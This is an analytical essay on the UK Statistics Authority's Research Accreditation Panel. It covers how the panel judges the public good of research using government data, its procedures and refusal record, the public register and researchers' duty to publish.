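Here pₒ is the share of judgements on which the coders agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each said yes. Kappa is 1 if they agree on everything and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Landis and Koch called agreement substantial for values from 0.61 to 0.80 and moderate for values from 0.41 to 0.60.

OSR's appendix shows where the two coders agreed, but not whether they agreed on a yes or on a no, so chance agreement (pₑ) can't be calculated exactly. Kappa would be highest if all seven disagreements went the same way and the coders otherwise said yes about as often as no. One coder would then have said yes 17 times and the other ten times. Chance agreement would be (17 × 10 + 11 × 18) / 28², or 0.47, and kappa would be (0.75 − 0.47) / (1 − 0.47), or about 0.53, so the coders' agreement was moderate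 at best.

Kappa is more likely to be about 0.50, the value if both coders said yes as often as the first researcher did across all 18 committee applications (66 times out of 126). It could also be much lower, about 0.22 if both said yes 80% of the time. With only 28 judgements, the sampling error is also large, roughly 0.3 in either direction around an estimate of 0.50. The coding method may be substantially reliable, but this check does not show that it is.

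The coders agreed every time on policy and public services, but for benefits to society and for official statistics they agreed on only two of four applications. The committee's figures for those two benefits are therefore the least reliable. This makes the apparent gap on benefits to society, between 33% of committee applicants and 83% of panel applicants, less reliable too. The panel's figures are unaffected, because counting filled boxes takes no interpretation.

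### What a self-written statement can prove

Applicants can fill in a box without showing that their project is likely to provide the benefit they claim, as two other statements that the UK Statistics Authority reproduces as good examples illustrate. In the statement for a project on organised crime in the Crown Court, the applicants filled in the box on replicating, validating or challenging existing research without naming any research they would check. They argued instead that better use of existing data would produce new insights. In the statement for a project on Covid-19 and working lives, part of the answer on benefits to society copies the wording of a different ground: "We will significantly extend understanding of social or economic trends or events".

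More generally, OSR says that applicants may write what they think the panel, the committee or the data owner wants to read, and may stress policy because they expect it to improve their chances. Academics have another reason to stress policy, because the Research Excellence Framework, the UK's national assessment of university research, gives credit for impact outside universities. Colleagues may also have revised the text before submission. OSR therefore warns that the applications may not show what researchers themselves believe, and recommends interviews or focus groups.

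OSR did not compare successful applications with refused ones, so it is unclear whether claiming policy relevance helps an application succeed. But if every applicant claims it, reviewers can't use the claim to tell good projects from bad ones.

Reviewers can learn more from details that are hard to invent and easy to check. They can find out whether the government is considering the policy that an applicant names, whether the dataset covers the right people and years, and whether the proposed method could answer the question. They could also ask a council whether it has agreed to meet the researchers. The Authority's advice to be specific is useful because reviewers can check a named policy and date more easily than a vague promise to inform policy, although the advice favours projects that have a policy to name.

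Another way to test a statement is to show it to people with no stake in the project. Research Data Scotland's *Public Impact Advisory Group* describes a pilot in which members of the public read the public-good statement and other parts of the Scottish form, then raise any concerns with the applicant. They can't approve or reject a project, but they can point out a claimed benefit that makes no sense to the people it is meant to help.

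## Who decides, and by what steps

Under the terms of reference the UK Statistics Authority adopted in June 2026, officials accredit projects that comply with the framework, and the panel decides only the applications that officials refer to it.

### From the form to a decision

An economist might want to use school and tax records to study a grant for teenagers from poor families. The economist would apply to the processing environment where the work would take place, not to the Authority. Staff there explain what the form requires and how long a decision is likely to take. The departments that own the records should normally agree to the project before accreditation.

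Staff at the environment then check the form against the Project Accreditation Tool, a set of checks that the panel has approved. If the project passes, the Authority accredits it and later reports it to the panel. If there are doubts, the application goes to the panel.

The Authority does not appear to publish the tool, so applicants can't see its exact contents. It presumably covers the six criteria for projects, since the Authority can't accredit a project that fails one of them. According to the Authority's minutes of panel meetings, the panel agreed in September 2021 to remove two categories that repeated information from the ethical review. A year later, the Authority reported that all the environments were using a new version of the tool, which followed changes to the form's questions on methods.

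It is also unclear exactly what triggers a referral. The terms of reference mention cases "where it is judged that independent advice and assurance is required", but do not specify who judges this. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Minutes 27 June 2022* (2022) record one definite trigger. The panel agreed that the Authority should refer a project if there were concerns about whether its method was valid and could deliver the promised benefit. This was partly so that the researchers could get the panel's advice on their methods.

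Novelty may also trigger a review by the panel. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Minutes* (2020) record that in July 2020 the panel asked to review any project using data that nobody had used for research before. That rule belonged to an earlier procedure, and the current terms don't repeat it. Officials would probably decide on my economist's project themselves if it applied a standard method to familiar records.

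### The panel's five questions

The Authority's web page lists five questions that the panel asks about each project:

1. Would the public benefit from it?
2. Does the proposed analysis have clear merit?
3. Could the team feasibly carry it out?
4. Have the applicants done enough to reduce any risks to privacy?
5. Has it passed a formal ethical review?

These questions come from the panel's original terms of reference, and they don't quite match the criteria that Parliament approved. The six conditions for projects don't include analytical merit or feasibility, yet the 2026 terms require the panel to decide only on compliance with the published criteria.

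The panel has noticed the problem with methods. In March 2022 members agreed that the code did not require them to review methodology, and that it was not their job to look for researchers' biases (UK Statistics Authority, *Research Accreditation Panel Minute*, 2022). Three months later they settled on a narrower check of whether the method is valid and can achieve the project's public good. This is easier to justify under the criteria, because it ties the method to the public benefit. At that meeting they also moved away from assessing whether methods were feasible, so the third question on the list looks left over from the earlier approach.

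Members judge each project's public good without comparing it with other research, so an application can't fail because someone else has proposed a better study. In March 2021, they asked for the terms of reference to make clear that they don't make this comparison, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Minute* (2021).

### How members vote

Members normally consider applications by correspondence and have five working days to respond. Every member assigned to an application must explicitly approve it. The panel can hold a difficult case for discussion at a meeting, but it meets only once a quarter unless the chair calls an extra meeting.

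The published rules conflict on how many members must take part. The terms of reference set a quorum of four for business by correspondence, but the UK Statistics Authority tells applicants that three members will consider each project. In both cases, at least one member must be independent. The guidance may be out of date, or the Authority may apply the quorum only to other kinds of business.

The number of reviewers matters because unanimity gives each one a veto. If each reviewer objected to one project in ten, independently of the others, three reviewers would all approve about 73% of projects and four would all approve about 66%. Real reviewers probably object to many of the same projects, so the true difference would be smaller, but adding a reviewer cannot make approval easier.

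### Who sits on the panel

The panel's terms of reference require an independent chair, at least six other independent members, at least three representatives of public bodies that provide data, and a senior representative of the National Statistician, who heads the official statistics system. The independent members should be senior researchers from different fields and sectors. An earlier version of the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Terms of Reference*, which lists the members as of September 2024, set the minimum number of these independent members at four.

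The Authority's page currently lists 18 people. Seven are independent, including the chair, Paul Boyle, who is vice-chancellor of Swansea University. The other eleven come from government departments, the devolved administrations and other public bodies, including HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the Department for Work and Pensions and NHS England.

Including officials makes sense because they know what their departments' data can show, and departments may be more willing to share data if they trust the people who accredit projects. But an official might be reluctant to approve research that could embarrass the government. Members have to declare outside interests and, where appropriate, withdraw from decisions, and the secretariat considers conflicts of interest when it assigns applications. However, the terms do not specifically stop officials from reviewing projects that use their own department's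 data, and guarantee only one independent reviewer per application.

The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Minutes 23 June 2025* (2025) record that a review of panel members' skills seemed to show large gaps in business and economics, although some members thought this was partly due to how the exercise grouped research areas. If the gaps are real, they matter, because economists use the scheme heavily. At least four of the seven new projects that the panel accredited at its July 2020 meeting were about businesses.

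Nobody sits on the panel to represent the general public, although participants in the 2022 workshops wanted members of the public to help decide whether a use of data serves the public good.

Membership should turn over more in future. From March 2026, members serve for five years and can renew for another three, except for those who belong because of their office. But the UK Statistics Authority restarted everyone's term, so even members who joined in 2019 could stay until 2034.

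### The data owner's consent

Until recently, the panel considered a project only after every data owner had agreed to it. This became a problem in May 2025, when a government project on business growth came before the panel without HMRC's approval. According to the UK Statistics Authority, its head of legal services told members that the code did not require owners to agree first, and that missing approval should not block an otherwise suitable project. The panel accredited an exploratory version of the project that would use only ONS data until HMRC agreed.

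Members were uneasy about this because applicants might use a favourable decision to pressure data owners. The 2026 terms are a compromise. Owners should still agree first, but in rare cases where this is difficult, the panel may accredit a project on condition that the owners agree later.

I think the worry about pressure is reasonable, but if the owner always decides first, it can end a project before anyone independent has considered its public good. If the panel decided first, a department that refused would be turning down research that independent reviewers had found to be in the public interest. It could still refuse, and might have good reasons, such as the cost of preparing the data or the risk of identifying someone, but it would probably feel more need to explain itself.

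### Appeals

Applicants can appeal against a panel decision within 28 working days, but only over how the panel made it. They need evidence that the panel departed from its standard procedures, or of another material irregularity. An economist could win by showing that a reviewer had an undeclared conflict of interest, but not by arguing that the panel underestimated the research's value.

The National Statistician convenes an appeals panel to hear the case. It consists of the chair of the Research Accreditation Panel, one of that panel's independent members (if possible, one who took no part in the original decision) and the chair of the National Statistician's Data Ethics Advisory Committee. They may add an independent expert on the subject, and the appeals panel's judgement is final. Two of the three standing members come from the Research Accreditation Panel, whose decision the applicant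 is challenging, so the appeal is less independent than it could be.

An appeal can also be slow. The appeals panel meets within 15 working days of the deadline for appeals, and the secretariat has 15 working days after the decision to tell the applicant. Even if the appeals panel decides at its first meeting, the process could take 58 working days, or nearly 12 weeks. Someone who disagrees with the panel's judgement would usually do better to revise the project and apply again.

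The UK Statistics Authority's 2026 draft criteria would give applicants a right to appeal to the Authority if it refused, suspended or withdrew a project's accreditation. The draft doesn't limit these appeals to procedural grounds, although the Authority could presumably keep that limit in its detailed rules. Neither the draft nor the current terms offer an appeal against a data owner's refusal.

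### How the work moved from the panel to officials

Officials had handled routine cases before the panel existed. The original version of the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Terms of Reference* notes that an earlier ONS body, the Microdata Release Panel, dealt with about 420 applications a year. About 360 of these passed "by precedent", meaning they were similar enough to an earlier approved project, and a formal panel considered only the other 60.

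The new panel kept this method. It met every four to six weeks and decided by consensus. Its secretariat could accredit projects that closely resembled ones the panel had already approved. At the July 2020 meeting, for example, members considered nine new projects and received a report on five others that the secretariat had approved by precedent. They were satisfied with the five, but wanted data owners to agree before officials approved projects using their data in this way.

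Waiting for meetings still caused delays. In December 2020 the panel began reviewing projects on an online platform, and members stressed that they wanted "positive rather than passive agreement", according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Minute* (2020). The average time to a decision fell from six weeks to eight working days. In March 2021 the panel dropped the precedent route from its terms because it considered the online process a replacement.

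At first, panel members made all the decisions. Applications were rising, and within months the UK Statistics Authority introduced the Project Accreditation Tool, which let the Authority and the processing environments accredit certain projects on the panel's behalf. A review after three months found that researchers waited less overall and that the tool was popular with the environments. In 2022, new terms described the panel as an independent oversight body with a second role of advising on how to make better use of the Act.

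The tool gives officials more freedom than precedent did. Under precedent, they had to point to a similar project that the panel had approved, so a new kind of project should always have reached the panel. With the tool, they only have to find that a project complies. This avoids the risk of repeating an early mistake, but officials could now approve a new kind of project without any independent person considering its public good.

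By a rough calculation, the panel could just about review every application without delegating any. The terms allow each member to receive up to four applications a month, so the 17 members other than the chair, who is exempt, could complete 68 reviews. That is enough for 22 projects with three reviewers each, or 17 with four, and the scheme has accredited about 16 projects a month on average since October 2019. But every member would have to work at the limit every month, and applications that fail or need a second look would add to the load. Delegation is a sensible way to save expert time if officials can recognise the cases that need expert review.

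The panel is more protective of its role when other bodies are involved. In March 2025 it supported a plan for Research Data Scotland to apply the Act's conditions to Scottish projects, but only if the panel kept the final decision on accreditation (UK Statistics Authority, *Research Accreditation Panel Minutes 31 March 2025*, 2025).

### What checks remain

The panel approves changes to the tool and receives periodic reports on the projects that officials accredit. It also gets yearly figures on how the service performs. According to the UK Statistics Authority, members asked at the December 2025 meeting for future figures to cover every accredited environment, including those that do not currently submit projects to the panel.

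In 2022 officials proposed checking whether accredited projects were staying within their approved scope. The panel agreed that officials should choose some projects at random and others based on risk, but warned that this would take a lot of staff time. The Authority does not appear to have published any results from these checks.

A project is checked again when it reaches its five-year limit. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Minutes 28 June 2024* (2024) describe a shorter form for researchers who need more time. They must justify the extension and have current approval from data owners. If the project has changed significantly, they must apply again from the start. Renewal normally lasts at most three years.

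None of these checks directly measures whether officials judge public good as the panel would. A simple test would be to give panel members a random sample of applications that officials had already accredited, without saying that they had been accredited, and count how many the members would have questioned.

This would be especially useful because one organisation can have several roles. ONS is the Authority's executive office, runs the largest processing environment, and owned most of the data available under the Act in 2021. A project using only ONS data could therefore get its consent, first check and accreditation from different parts of one organisation, without the panel deciding anything.

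### Could politicians misuse the test?

"Public interest" is a loose phrase that a politician could use as an excuse to block unwelcome research. Something like this happened in Australia on Christmas Eve 2021, when the acting education minister rejected six research grants that the Australian Research Council's College of Experts had recommended. The minister cited value for taxpayers' money and the national interest. Two mathematicians resigned from the college in protest, and Francis and Sims (2022) explain why in *Pub-Test Folly*.

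In the experts' review, at least two college members had read each proposal of 50 to 100 pages in full and chosen four specialists to assess it as well. Members then discussed the applications over several days. Francis and Sims complain that the minister replaced this review with a "pub test" of whether an ordinary person could see a project's value from a short summary. They argue that the benefits of research are often hard for non-specialists to see, and that experts will stop giving their time if ministers can overrule them on a whim.

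Elected ministers are accountable for public money, which is an argument for giving them the last word on how to spend it. Francis and Sims accept that governments should set priorities and criteria in advance, and the criteria they endorse include benefit to society. They object to a minister applying such a test to individual projects after the experts have finished. This suggests that the main danger is who applies a public-interest test and when, more than the test itself.

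Australia has since changed its law along these lines. The Australian Research Council Amendment (Review Response) Act 2024 gave a new board the power to approve most of the council's grants. The minister can still block a grant for reasons of security, defence or international relations.

The UK scheme already keeps ministers out of accreditation. The Act gives the decision to the Authority, and panel members must decide free from "personal or political influence or judgement". That rule would be hard to enforce on its own, because many members are civil servants who work for ministers. It probably matters more that the panel's decisions don't need a minister's approval, and that at least one independent member must agree to each project the panel accredits.

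Politicians can interfere much more easily through the data owner's consent than through the panel. If a minister disliked a proposed study, the department could refuse to share its data. The Ministry of Justice could have refused data for Lymperopoulou's research on sentencing. Such a refusal could also attract less attention than the Australian vetoes, because the panel's terms require published reasons only for applications that the panel rejects.

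## What is refused, returned or narrowed

By July 2020, the panel had been accrediting projects for nearly a year and had not completely rejected any application. According to the UK Statistics Authority, members attributed this to the extensive support researchers get while preparing applications. The members asked officials to report how many applications ended before reaching the panel.

The panel had received 90 applications and refused none, which is unlikely to be luck. If each application had a one in 20 chance of being refused, the chance of no refusals would have been about 1% over 90 decisions, or about 5% if the panel had decided only 60 by then. So outright refusals were rare, but this doesn't show whether the panel's scrutiny was strict or lax.

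### Refusals since 2020

The Authority does not appear to have published a count of refusals since then. The minutes of nine panel meetings between December 2023 and December 2025 record no refusals. Members received performance figures at several of these meetings, but the published minutes include few of them. They do include a UK Statistics Authority figure from December 2023, which shows that data owners' use of the Project Accreditation Tool had risen from 63% to 89% of projects. By March 2024, officials were accrediting most projects themselves, so the panel's own refusals would now be weak evidence about the scheme as a whole.

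Members have repeatedly asked for better figures, but mostly ones that would not show how often the public-good test stops a project. In March 2024, according to the UK Statistics Authority, they asked what effect accredited projects were having on society and the economy. That December they asked how long researchers wait from start to finish, and in March 2025 the UK Statistics Authority recorded a similar request about processing environments.

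The panel's terms of reference include a commitment to publish a summary of rejected applications, with reasons. The commitment was in an early version from the UK Statistics Authority, which retained it in June 2026. The panel's web page has no such summary. The simplest explanation is that the panel has never rejected an application, in which case the Authority has kept its commitment. The Authority could confirm this with a short statement.

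The early version also provided for publishing project proposals and the panel's discussions of them. The current one provides only for publishing minutes of discussions at meetings, and members must sign an undertaking not to disclose information from applications. This protects researchers' unpublished ideas but makes it harder for outsiders to find out why the panel sent a project back.

Even a complete list of the panel's refusals would leave out projects that a data owner had turned down. Under the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Terms of Reference August 2022* (2022), owners had to agree first, so if HMRC refused to share tax records for a study, the study never reached the panel.

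### Four meetings in 2020

The best evidence comes from the second half of 2020, when members still decided most new projects at meetings and the Authority published the totals:

| Meeting | New projects considered | Accredited at the meeting | Not accredited at the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| September | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| October | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| December | 22 | 16 | 6 |
| Total | 58 | 41 | 17 |

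The panel therefore held back 29% of new projects when it first considered them. This overstates how often applicants in general were held back, because officials separately accredited projects that closely resembled earlier ones, including 15 at the first three meetings. With these included, 40 of 51 projects (78%) passed without delay.

The panel can still accredit a project it has held back. In October 2020, it accredited three earlier projects whose researchers had made major revisions at its request, according to the UK Statistics Authority. They covered estimates of the productivity gains from information technology, wellbeing in different occupations, and how voting at an early age affects what people choose to study. The three projects may have been among the eight left over from July and September. In July, the panel had also agreed to accredit a project on local flare-ups of Covid-19,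 subject to minor revisions.

The minutes do not record what was wrong with the three projects or what their researchers changed. The panel might have asked the voting team to describe the public benefit better, drop some of the data or fix a statistical problem. The minutes also list only the projects that succeeded, so an outsider can't find out what happened to the others.

Similarity to existing work did not count against an application. In September 2020, the UK Statistics Authority recorded that a growing number of applications covered similar topics. Members thought some duplication was useful because it lets researchers check each other's results, and they asked processing environments to put similar teams in touch. They also wanted applicants to consider, before submitting, how the pandemic might affect studies that were not about Covid-19. Advice like this can change a project substantially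 even if the application is not refused.

The UK Statistics Authority reported the December figures just before the panel stopped deciding most projects at meetings. The minutes from December 2023 onwards contain no comparable totals.

### What a refusal rate of zero can mean

The number of refusals is hard to interpret because it leaves out researchers who give up before applying and projects that pass only after revision. Suppose 100 researchers ask a processing environment about using government data. Thirty give up while drafting their applications, and the other 70 submit them. Reviewers return 15 for revision, and all 15 pass at the second attempt, so the reviewers accredit 70 projects and refuse none.

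This could happen under very strict screening or under almost none:

| What happens | Invented number | With strict screening | With hardly any screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers give up while drafting | 30 | Staff explain that the projects would mainly benefit private clients | The researchers lose their funding, change jobs or find published data that will do |
| Reviewers return the application | 15 | The researchers have to change their question or give up data they don't need | The researchers have to add a missing signature |
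| Reviewers accredit it at once | 55 | The researchers designed the project to meet the criteria | Reviewers approve whatever they receive |
| Reviewers refuse it | 0 | No unsuitable projects are left | Nobody looks for reasons to refuse |

With strict screening, the test stops 30 projects and improves 15 more. With hardly any, it stops none and improves none. The share of projects that the test stops is:

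> **Share stopped = (a × D + R) / N**

N is the number of enquiries, D is the number of researchers who drop out, and R is the number of refusals. The variable a is the share of dropouts who leave because their project would fail the test. Here R is zero, so the share of projects the test stops depends only on a and can be anything from 0% to 30%. If a third of the dropouts leave because of the test, it stops 10% of projects.

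The UK scheme does not appear to publish N, D or a. Even if it did, the formula would not count those who read the criteria and never enquire, probably including the supermarket chain looking for new sites.

The panel's explanation for its record is plausible and fits the strict version. Similarly, universities rarely fail doctoral students at the final examination, because supervisors usually advise weak candidates not to submit yet. But support staff can also help applicants describe a weak project more persuasively, which would reduce refusals without improving the research. To distinguish these effects, staff could ask researchers who dropped out why they did so, and compare the first and final drafts of those who stayed.

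The 2020 figures are evidence against the most lax version, in which reviewers approve everything, because reviewers held back 17 of 58 projects. The figures don't show that any of the 17 had a problem with public good.

### Projects without clear questions

Later minutes describe a few cases in more detail, and overly broad proposals are a recurring problem. The panel normally accredits a project with defined questions, but some researchers would prefer accreditation for a whole programme, so that they could add related questions without a full application each time.

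Ed Humpherson, who heads the Office for Statistics Regulation, raised this idea with the panel in March 2024. He suggested, without formally recommending it, that the Five Safes could refer to "safe programmes" instead of safe projects. Researchers would have less to redo if a dataset turned out to lack the variables they expected, and reviewers could spend more effort checking results before release. Members replied that researchers should still state their questions and first planned analyses in advance, and later explain any changes. Otherwise nobody could tell which results came from planned tests and which came from trying many analyses.

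In December 2024 officials brought a test case from the Integrated Data Service, another processing environment run by ONS. Members supported the idea of accrediting programmes but found this one too broad, according to the UK Statistics Authority. They wanted a programme to have a broad question, specific initial questions under it, and a method for each question or group of questions. Researchers would report regularly on their findings and what they planned to study next. New questions could then go through a quicker approval process if ethical reviewers and data owners had agreed to them.

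Researchers on a programme about young people's earnings, for example, might first ask whether apprentices earn more at 25 than classmates who stayed in full-time education, and later whether the difference varies by region. If their application gave the topic only as "young people and work", reviewers would find it much harder to judge, because they could not tell which records the team needed.

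The panel advised officials to help the service submit a narrower version of the test case, with a plan to broaden it later. This seems a reasonable compromise, because the panel could see how the researchers used a limited accreditation before extending it.

The business growth project of May 2025 had a similar weakness. The panel accredited only an exploratory version with ONS data, partly because HMRC had not given consent, but members also had doubts about the application itself. The UK Statistics Authority records that they questioned officials about the method, the treatment of bias and the use of Real Time Information, which is payroll data that employers send to HMRC. They thought more research questions would have strengthened the application, and that it should have emphasised its links to a "starting point" project already accredited under the same lead researcher.

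The panel planned another special meeting to consider an updated application once HMRC agreed. The project doesn't appear in the minutes of the panel's next three meetings, in June, September and December 2025, so it is unclear whether the researchers got the tax data.

At the same meeting, the panel did accredit a broad NHS England programme on health, work, prevention and inequalities, after asking about its methods. It also considered a draft framework for research programmes that would track progress with milestones, and asked officials to add an approval process alongside the milestones.

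### Whether to keep exploratory projects

In December 2025, the ONS Secure Research Service proposed to stop offering exploratory projects, in which researchers check whether a dataset can answer their question. According to the UK Statistics Authority, members agreed that the current system was inefficient and discussed other ways to meet the need.

Often the researcher only needs to know how many people the data cover. Someone who wants to study the earnings of stonemasons, for example, may have to abandon the idea if the records contain only 40 of them. Staff could provide the count in a summary table that identifies nobody, so the researcher would not need access to the records. The panel also suggested that researchers could test feasibility on synthetic data, or apply for a full project on the understanding that they would check its viability first.

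Exploratory projects also fit the criteria poorly, because accredited researchers are supposed to publish their results and the service does not let them publish from these projects. An exploratory project therefore has to be justified by the expected public benefit of a later, full project. If the ban on publishing applied to the business growth project, the panel's decision restricted what the team could publish as well as which data it could use.

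Members did not settle the question. They asked the service to look into summary tables and to discuss the future of exploratory projects with the panel's chair.

### The reasons, sorted by criterion

The obstacles that the minutes describe can be compared with the six criteria for projects:

| Obstacle | Where it arose | Closest criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Questions or methods not specific enough | The 2024 research programme and the business growth project | Data, and indirectly public interest |
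| Data owner had not agreed | The business growth project | None, because consent is a separate requirement |
| Someone might identify people in the data | Several ONS projects in 2025 | Lawfulness, through the Act's rule on de-identification |
| University ethics review too light | A general concern in 2024 | Ethics |
| Researchers could not publish | Exploratory projects | Transparency |
| Project would not serve the public good | No recorded case | Public interest |

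The risk of identification delayed several projects at the ONS Secure Research Service in 2025. That June, the UK Statistics Authority recorded a discussion of what "reasonably likely" means in the Act's rule on de-identification. Members also suggested weighing the benefits of the research against the risk, although the rule does not mention benefits.

The Authority's Centre for Applied Data Ethics raised the concern about ethics with the panel in March 2024. It said that many universities and other institutions treat the reuse of existing data, particularly government records, as ethically harmless, and approve it automatically after receiving basic information. The centre thought these approvals did not always meet the code's standard. The panel asked for case studies and a proposed policy, and wanted any solution not to slow researchers down. The minutes don't mention any project that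 failed because of a weak ethics review.

In September 2025, the Integrated Data Service announced that it would no longer accept unsolicited applications from outside, because ONS wanted to focus its resources on its main statistics, according to the UK Statistics Authority. Projects that were already accredited could continue.

Lack of public good is never the stated reason for stopping or narrowing a project in these cases. The panel held back 17 projects in 2020, and this could have been the reason in some cases. It could also explain some objections to breadth or method, since reviewers have little reason to expect a benefit from a study with no clear question. Since 2022, officials have had to refer projects whose methods might not deliver the promised benefit, so a doubt about public good could easily be recorded as a doubt about statistics.

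Still, perhaps almost nobody fails the public-interest condition, since applicants know the six grounds in advance, need to meet only one, and can get help with the form. If the condition has much effect, it is probably mostly on who applies and how they design their projects.

### A scheme that publishes its refusals

ClinicalStudyDataRequest, a website through which drug companies share anonymised patient data from clinical trials, is more open about refusals. Its page *Did Not Meet Requirements* lists proposals that failed the companies' checks, with a number for each proposal, the company concerned and the reason. Some proposals appear more than once, a few of them under a reason that seems to belong to another company. Without the repeats, there are 25:

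| Reason | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Did not ask for anonymised data on individual patients | 10 |
| Competed with the company's own publication plans | 4 |
| Needed data that the trials had not collected | 3 |
| Would not publish an AI model or code for broad non-commercial use | 2 |
| Other reasons, with one proposal each | 6 |

The six other reasons include a conflict with the company's policies on patients' consent, a drug still going through regulatory procedures, and images that were difficult to anonymise.

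Most of these are practical problems, and many applicants had asked for something the scheme does not offer. But Boehringer Ingelheim, Novartis and Bayer turned down four proposals because they competed with the companies' own plans to publish, which is a conflict of interest. A company may have good reasons to let its own scientists publish first, but the public might benefit more from an independent analysis. Readers can debate these refusals because the companies gave their reasons.

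The two refusals over AI, both by the drug company GSK, are the closest to a public-good test. GSK requires academics who train a model on its data to publish the model and code so that others can use them widely for non-commercial purposes. It did not object to the topic of the research, but refused because the applicants' plans did not meet this condition.

The page does not give the total number of proposals, so readers can't calculate a refusal rate from it. It also leaves out researchers who gave up or revised their plans, although companies usually ask for more information before they turn a proposal down, according to the page. The UK figures have some of the same gaps.

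Its main advantage is that it covers refusals by data holders, which the UK panel's promise to publish reasons does not cover. A comparable UK list could give the department, the type of data and the reason for each refusal without naming the researcher. The Authority could add how many applications reviewers returned under each criterion, and how many of those it later accredited.

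## The public register and the duty to publish

The Authority publishes little about refusals, but it lists the projects it accredits in a public register, downloadable as a spreadsheet. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Public Registers*, the list is correct to 1 June 2026. It covers projects under the Act and, since September 2021, those on the older Approved Researcher gateway. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Minutes 7 December 2023* (2023) record that officials had automated the entry of new projects and had brought 105 older ones, dating from the Microdata Release Panel's time, under the Act.

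### What an entry contains

Each entry has six fields. This one comes from a version of the register that the UK Statistics Authority published in April 2025:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Project number and name | "The impact of the National Living Wage on Employment, Hours, Earnings and Household Income" (number 2020/021) |
| Researchers | Five people from the Institute for Fiscal Studies and one from the London School of Economics, all by name |
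| Legal gateway | Digital Economy Act 2017 |
| Data | Two ONS surveys: the Annual Population Survey and the Annual Survey of Hours and Earnings |
| Processing environment | ONS Secure Research Service |
| Accreditation date | 20 April 2020 |

An outsider can see the research question from the title, and anyone who wants to check the findings knows whom to ask and which data to apply for. DARE UK, a publicly funded programme that aims to coordinate the country's secure research facilities, called the register "a great example of proactive transparency", according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Minutes 30 September 2022* (2022).

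Other titles are much less informative. "Business dynamism" is the full title of a project by four ONS staff and a researcher at Imperial College. An economist would guess that it concerns how quickly firms open, grow and close, but could not tell what decision it might inform.

"Medina Valley Marine Sector Proposition and Funding" is harder to interpret. A consultant at Hardisty Jones Associates ran this project using an ONS database of businesses. The title suggests a case for funding marine firms on the Isle of Wight. That funding could benefit the local economy, a private client or both. Applicants must tell the Authority if an outside organisation commissioned the work, but the register has no field for the client.

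Readers of the register mostly have to infer a project's purpose from its title. This matters because at least nine of the first 46 entries name someone from a consultancy or commercial research firm. Many of these projects probably had a clear public purpose. Ipsos MORI, for example, was evaluating the Energy Entrepreneurs Fund, a government scheme.

### What is missing

The register does not include the applicant's public-good statement or the ground the applicant relied on, so outsiders can see that the Authority thought a project was in the public interest but not why. It also omits the result of the research, which means they can't compare what the researchers promised with what they found.

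The Authority could easily fix part of this by adding columns to the register for the abstract and the ground. Its 2021 guidance told applicants to write a 100-word abstract for publication, and they have to specify the ground anyway, so researchers would have no extra work.

The register also doesn't show whether a project is exploratory, and so barred from publishing, unless its title includes this. If a reader finds no results for a project, it may have been exploratory, it may still be going on, or the researchers may have failed to publish when they should have.

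Entries can also change after accreditation. A project on housing and employment has an accreditation date of 17 January 2020, but its data include the Business Impact of COVID-19 Survey, which ONS can't have been running that early. The team must have added the survey later. It is sensible to let researchers add data, but the entry has only one date, so readers can't tell which data the reviewers originally agreed to without comparing old copies of the register.

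Gaps in the project numbers may point to applications that failed. Project 2019/025 was accredited in February 2020, a month after project 2019/026, so officials seem to assign numbers before the decision. A missing number might therefore belong to a refused or abandoned project. It might also belong to a duplicate, so a gap would justify little more than asking the Authority about it.

Under the 2026 draft criteria, the UK Statistics Authority must keep a public register of researchers, but publishing an overview of projects is optional (it "may also choose to publish" one). According to the Authority, the panel's terms of reference contain a firmer promise to publish a list of projects.

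### medConfidential's criticism

In May 2020 medConfidential, which campaigns on medical privacy, criticised transparency under the Act in comments on a government review. Much of the criticism concerned the Act's other data-sharing powers, such as those for tackling fraud and debt, which have their own registers. The group welcomed these registers but complained that officials had not published the applications and minutes behind the entries, despite its requests going back well over a year. It wanted each register to have a "documents" tab. The research register has a similar gap, because the Authority publishes the panel's minutes but not the applications.

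medConfidential objected mainly to how government departments used the research power. It argued that departments took advantage of the power's separate transparency rules, and that some sought academic funding for work they couldn't justify paying for themselves. It also accused ADR UK of offering departments "secret funded projects" in return for more data, but did not identify a specific deal.

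The group recommended that ADR UK publish substantive details of every project and put all outputs online. It also wanted a limit on how much ADR UK could pay towards civil servants' work on short-term projects, and designed the limit to block funding for the Ministry of Justice's Data First programme.

Data First supplied the records for Lymperopoulou's research on sentencing, which reflected badly on the courts and led the ministry to publish better statistics. But it is a poor example, because the ministry might have paid for the programme itself and one good result doesn't settle whether other projects were too secretive.

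I think medConfidential made a stronger point when it suggested asking whether the outputs and proposals of any government project that claims to be research are public. The Act's scheme does much better on outputs than on proposals. The panel's 2022 minutes on publication do not mention medConfidential, but they show members dealing with the same problem of departments that would rather not publish.

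### The duty to publish results

Under the 2018 criteria, researchers must publish all their results and commit to discussing useful findings with the main stakeholders. The results must be openly available in a way that is likely to be permanent, and researchers must acknowledge the public authority that supplied the data, so that others can verify the research.

In September 2022, officials asked the panel whether a project that produced only an internal report would meet this condition. The panel decided that it would not, according to the UK Statistics Authority, and that researchers could write an internal report only if they also published their findings openly. At the panel's request, a question about stakeholders was also added to the application form.

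Three months later, officials reported that more applicants, especially government departments, were asking for exemptions. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Minutes 06 December 2022* (2022) record that panel members wanted transparency to remain the default for everyone. The members would consider an exemption only if the risks of publishing outweighed the potential benefits, which is the test in the code of practice. Until there was a policy, officials were to refer to the panel any project that couldn't be fully transparent.

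Members gave two examples of when an exemption might be reasonable. One was preliminary research that turned out not to be feasible. The other was a project that failed to achieve its public benefit and instead produced outcomes that could harm the public.

The second example is risky. Suppose ten teams study job-training schemes, and four find that the schemes lowered people's earnings. If those four don't publish because their findings might discourage people from training, ministers will see only the six more favourable studies and may expand schemes that do harm. Members may have had other cases in mind, such as findings that could stigmatise a small group. But a disappointing result is often a project's most useful finding, and the 2018 criteria rightly require researchers to publish it.

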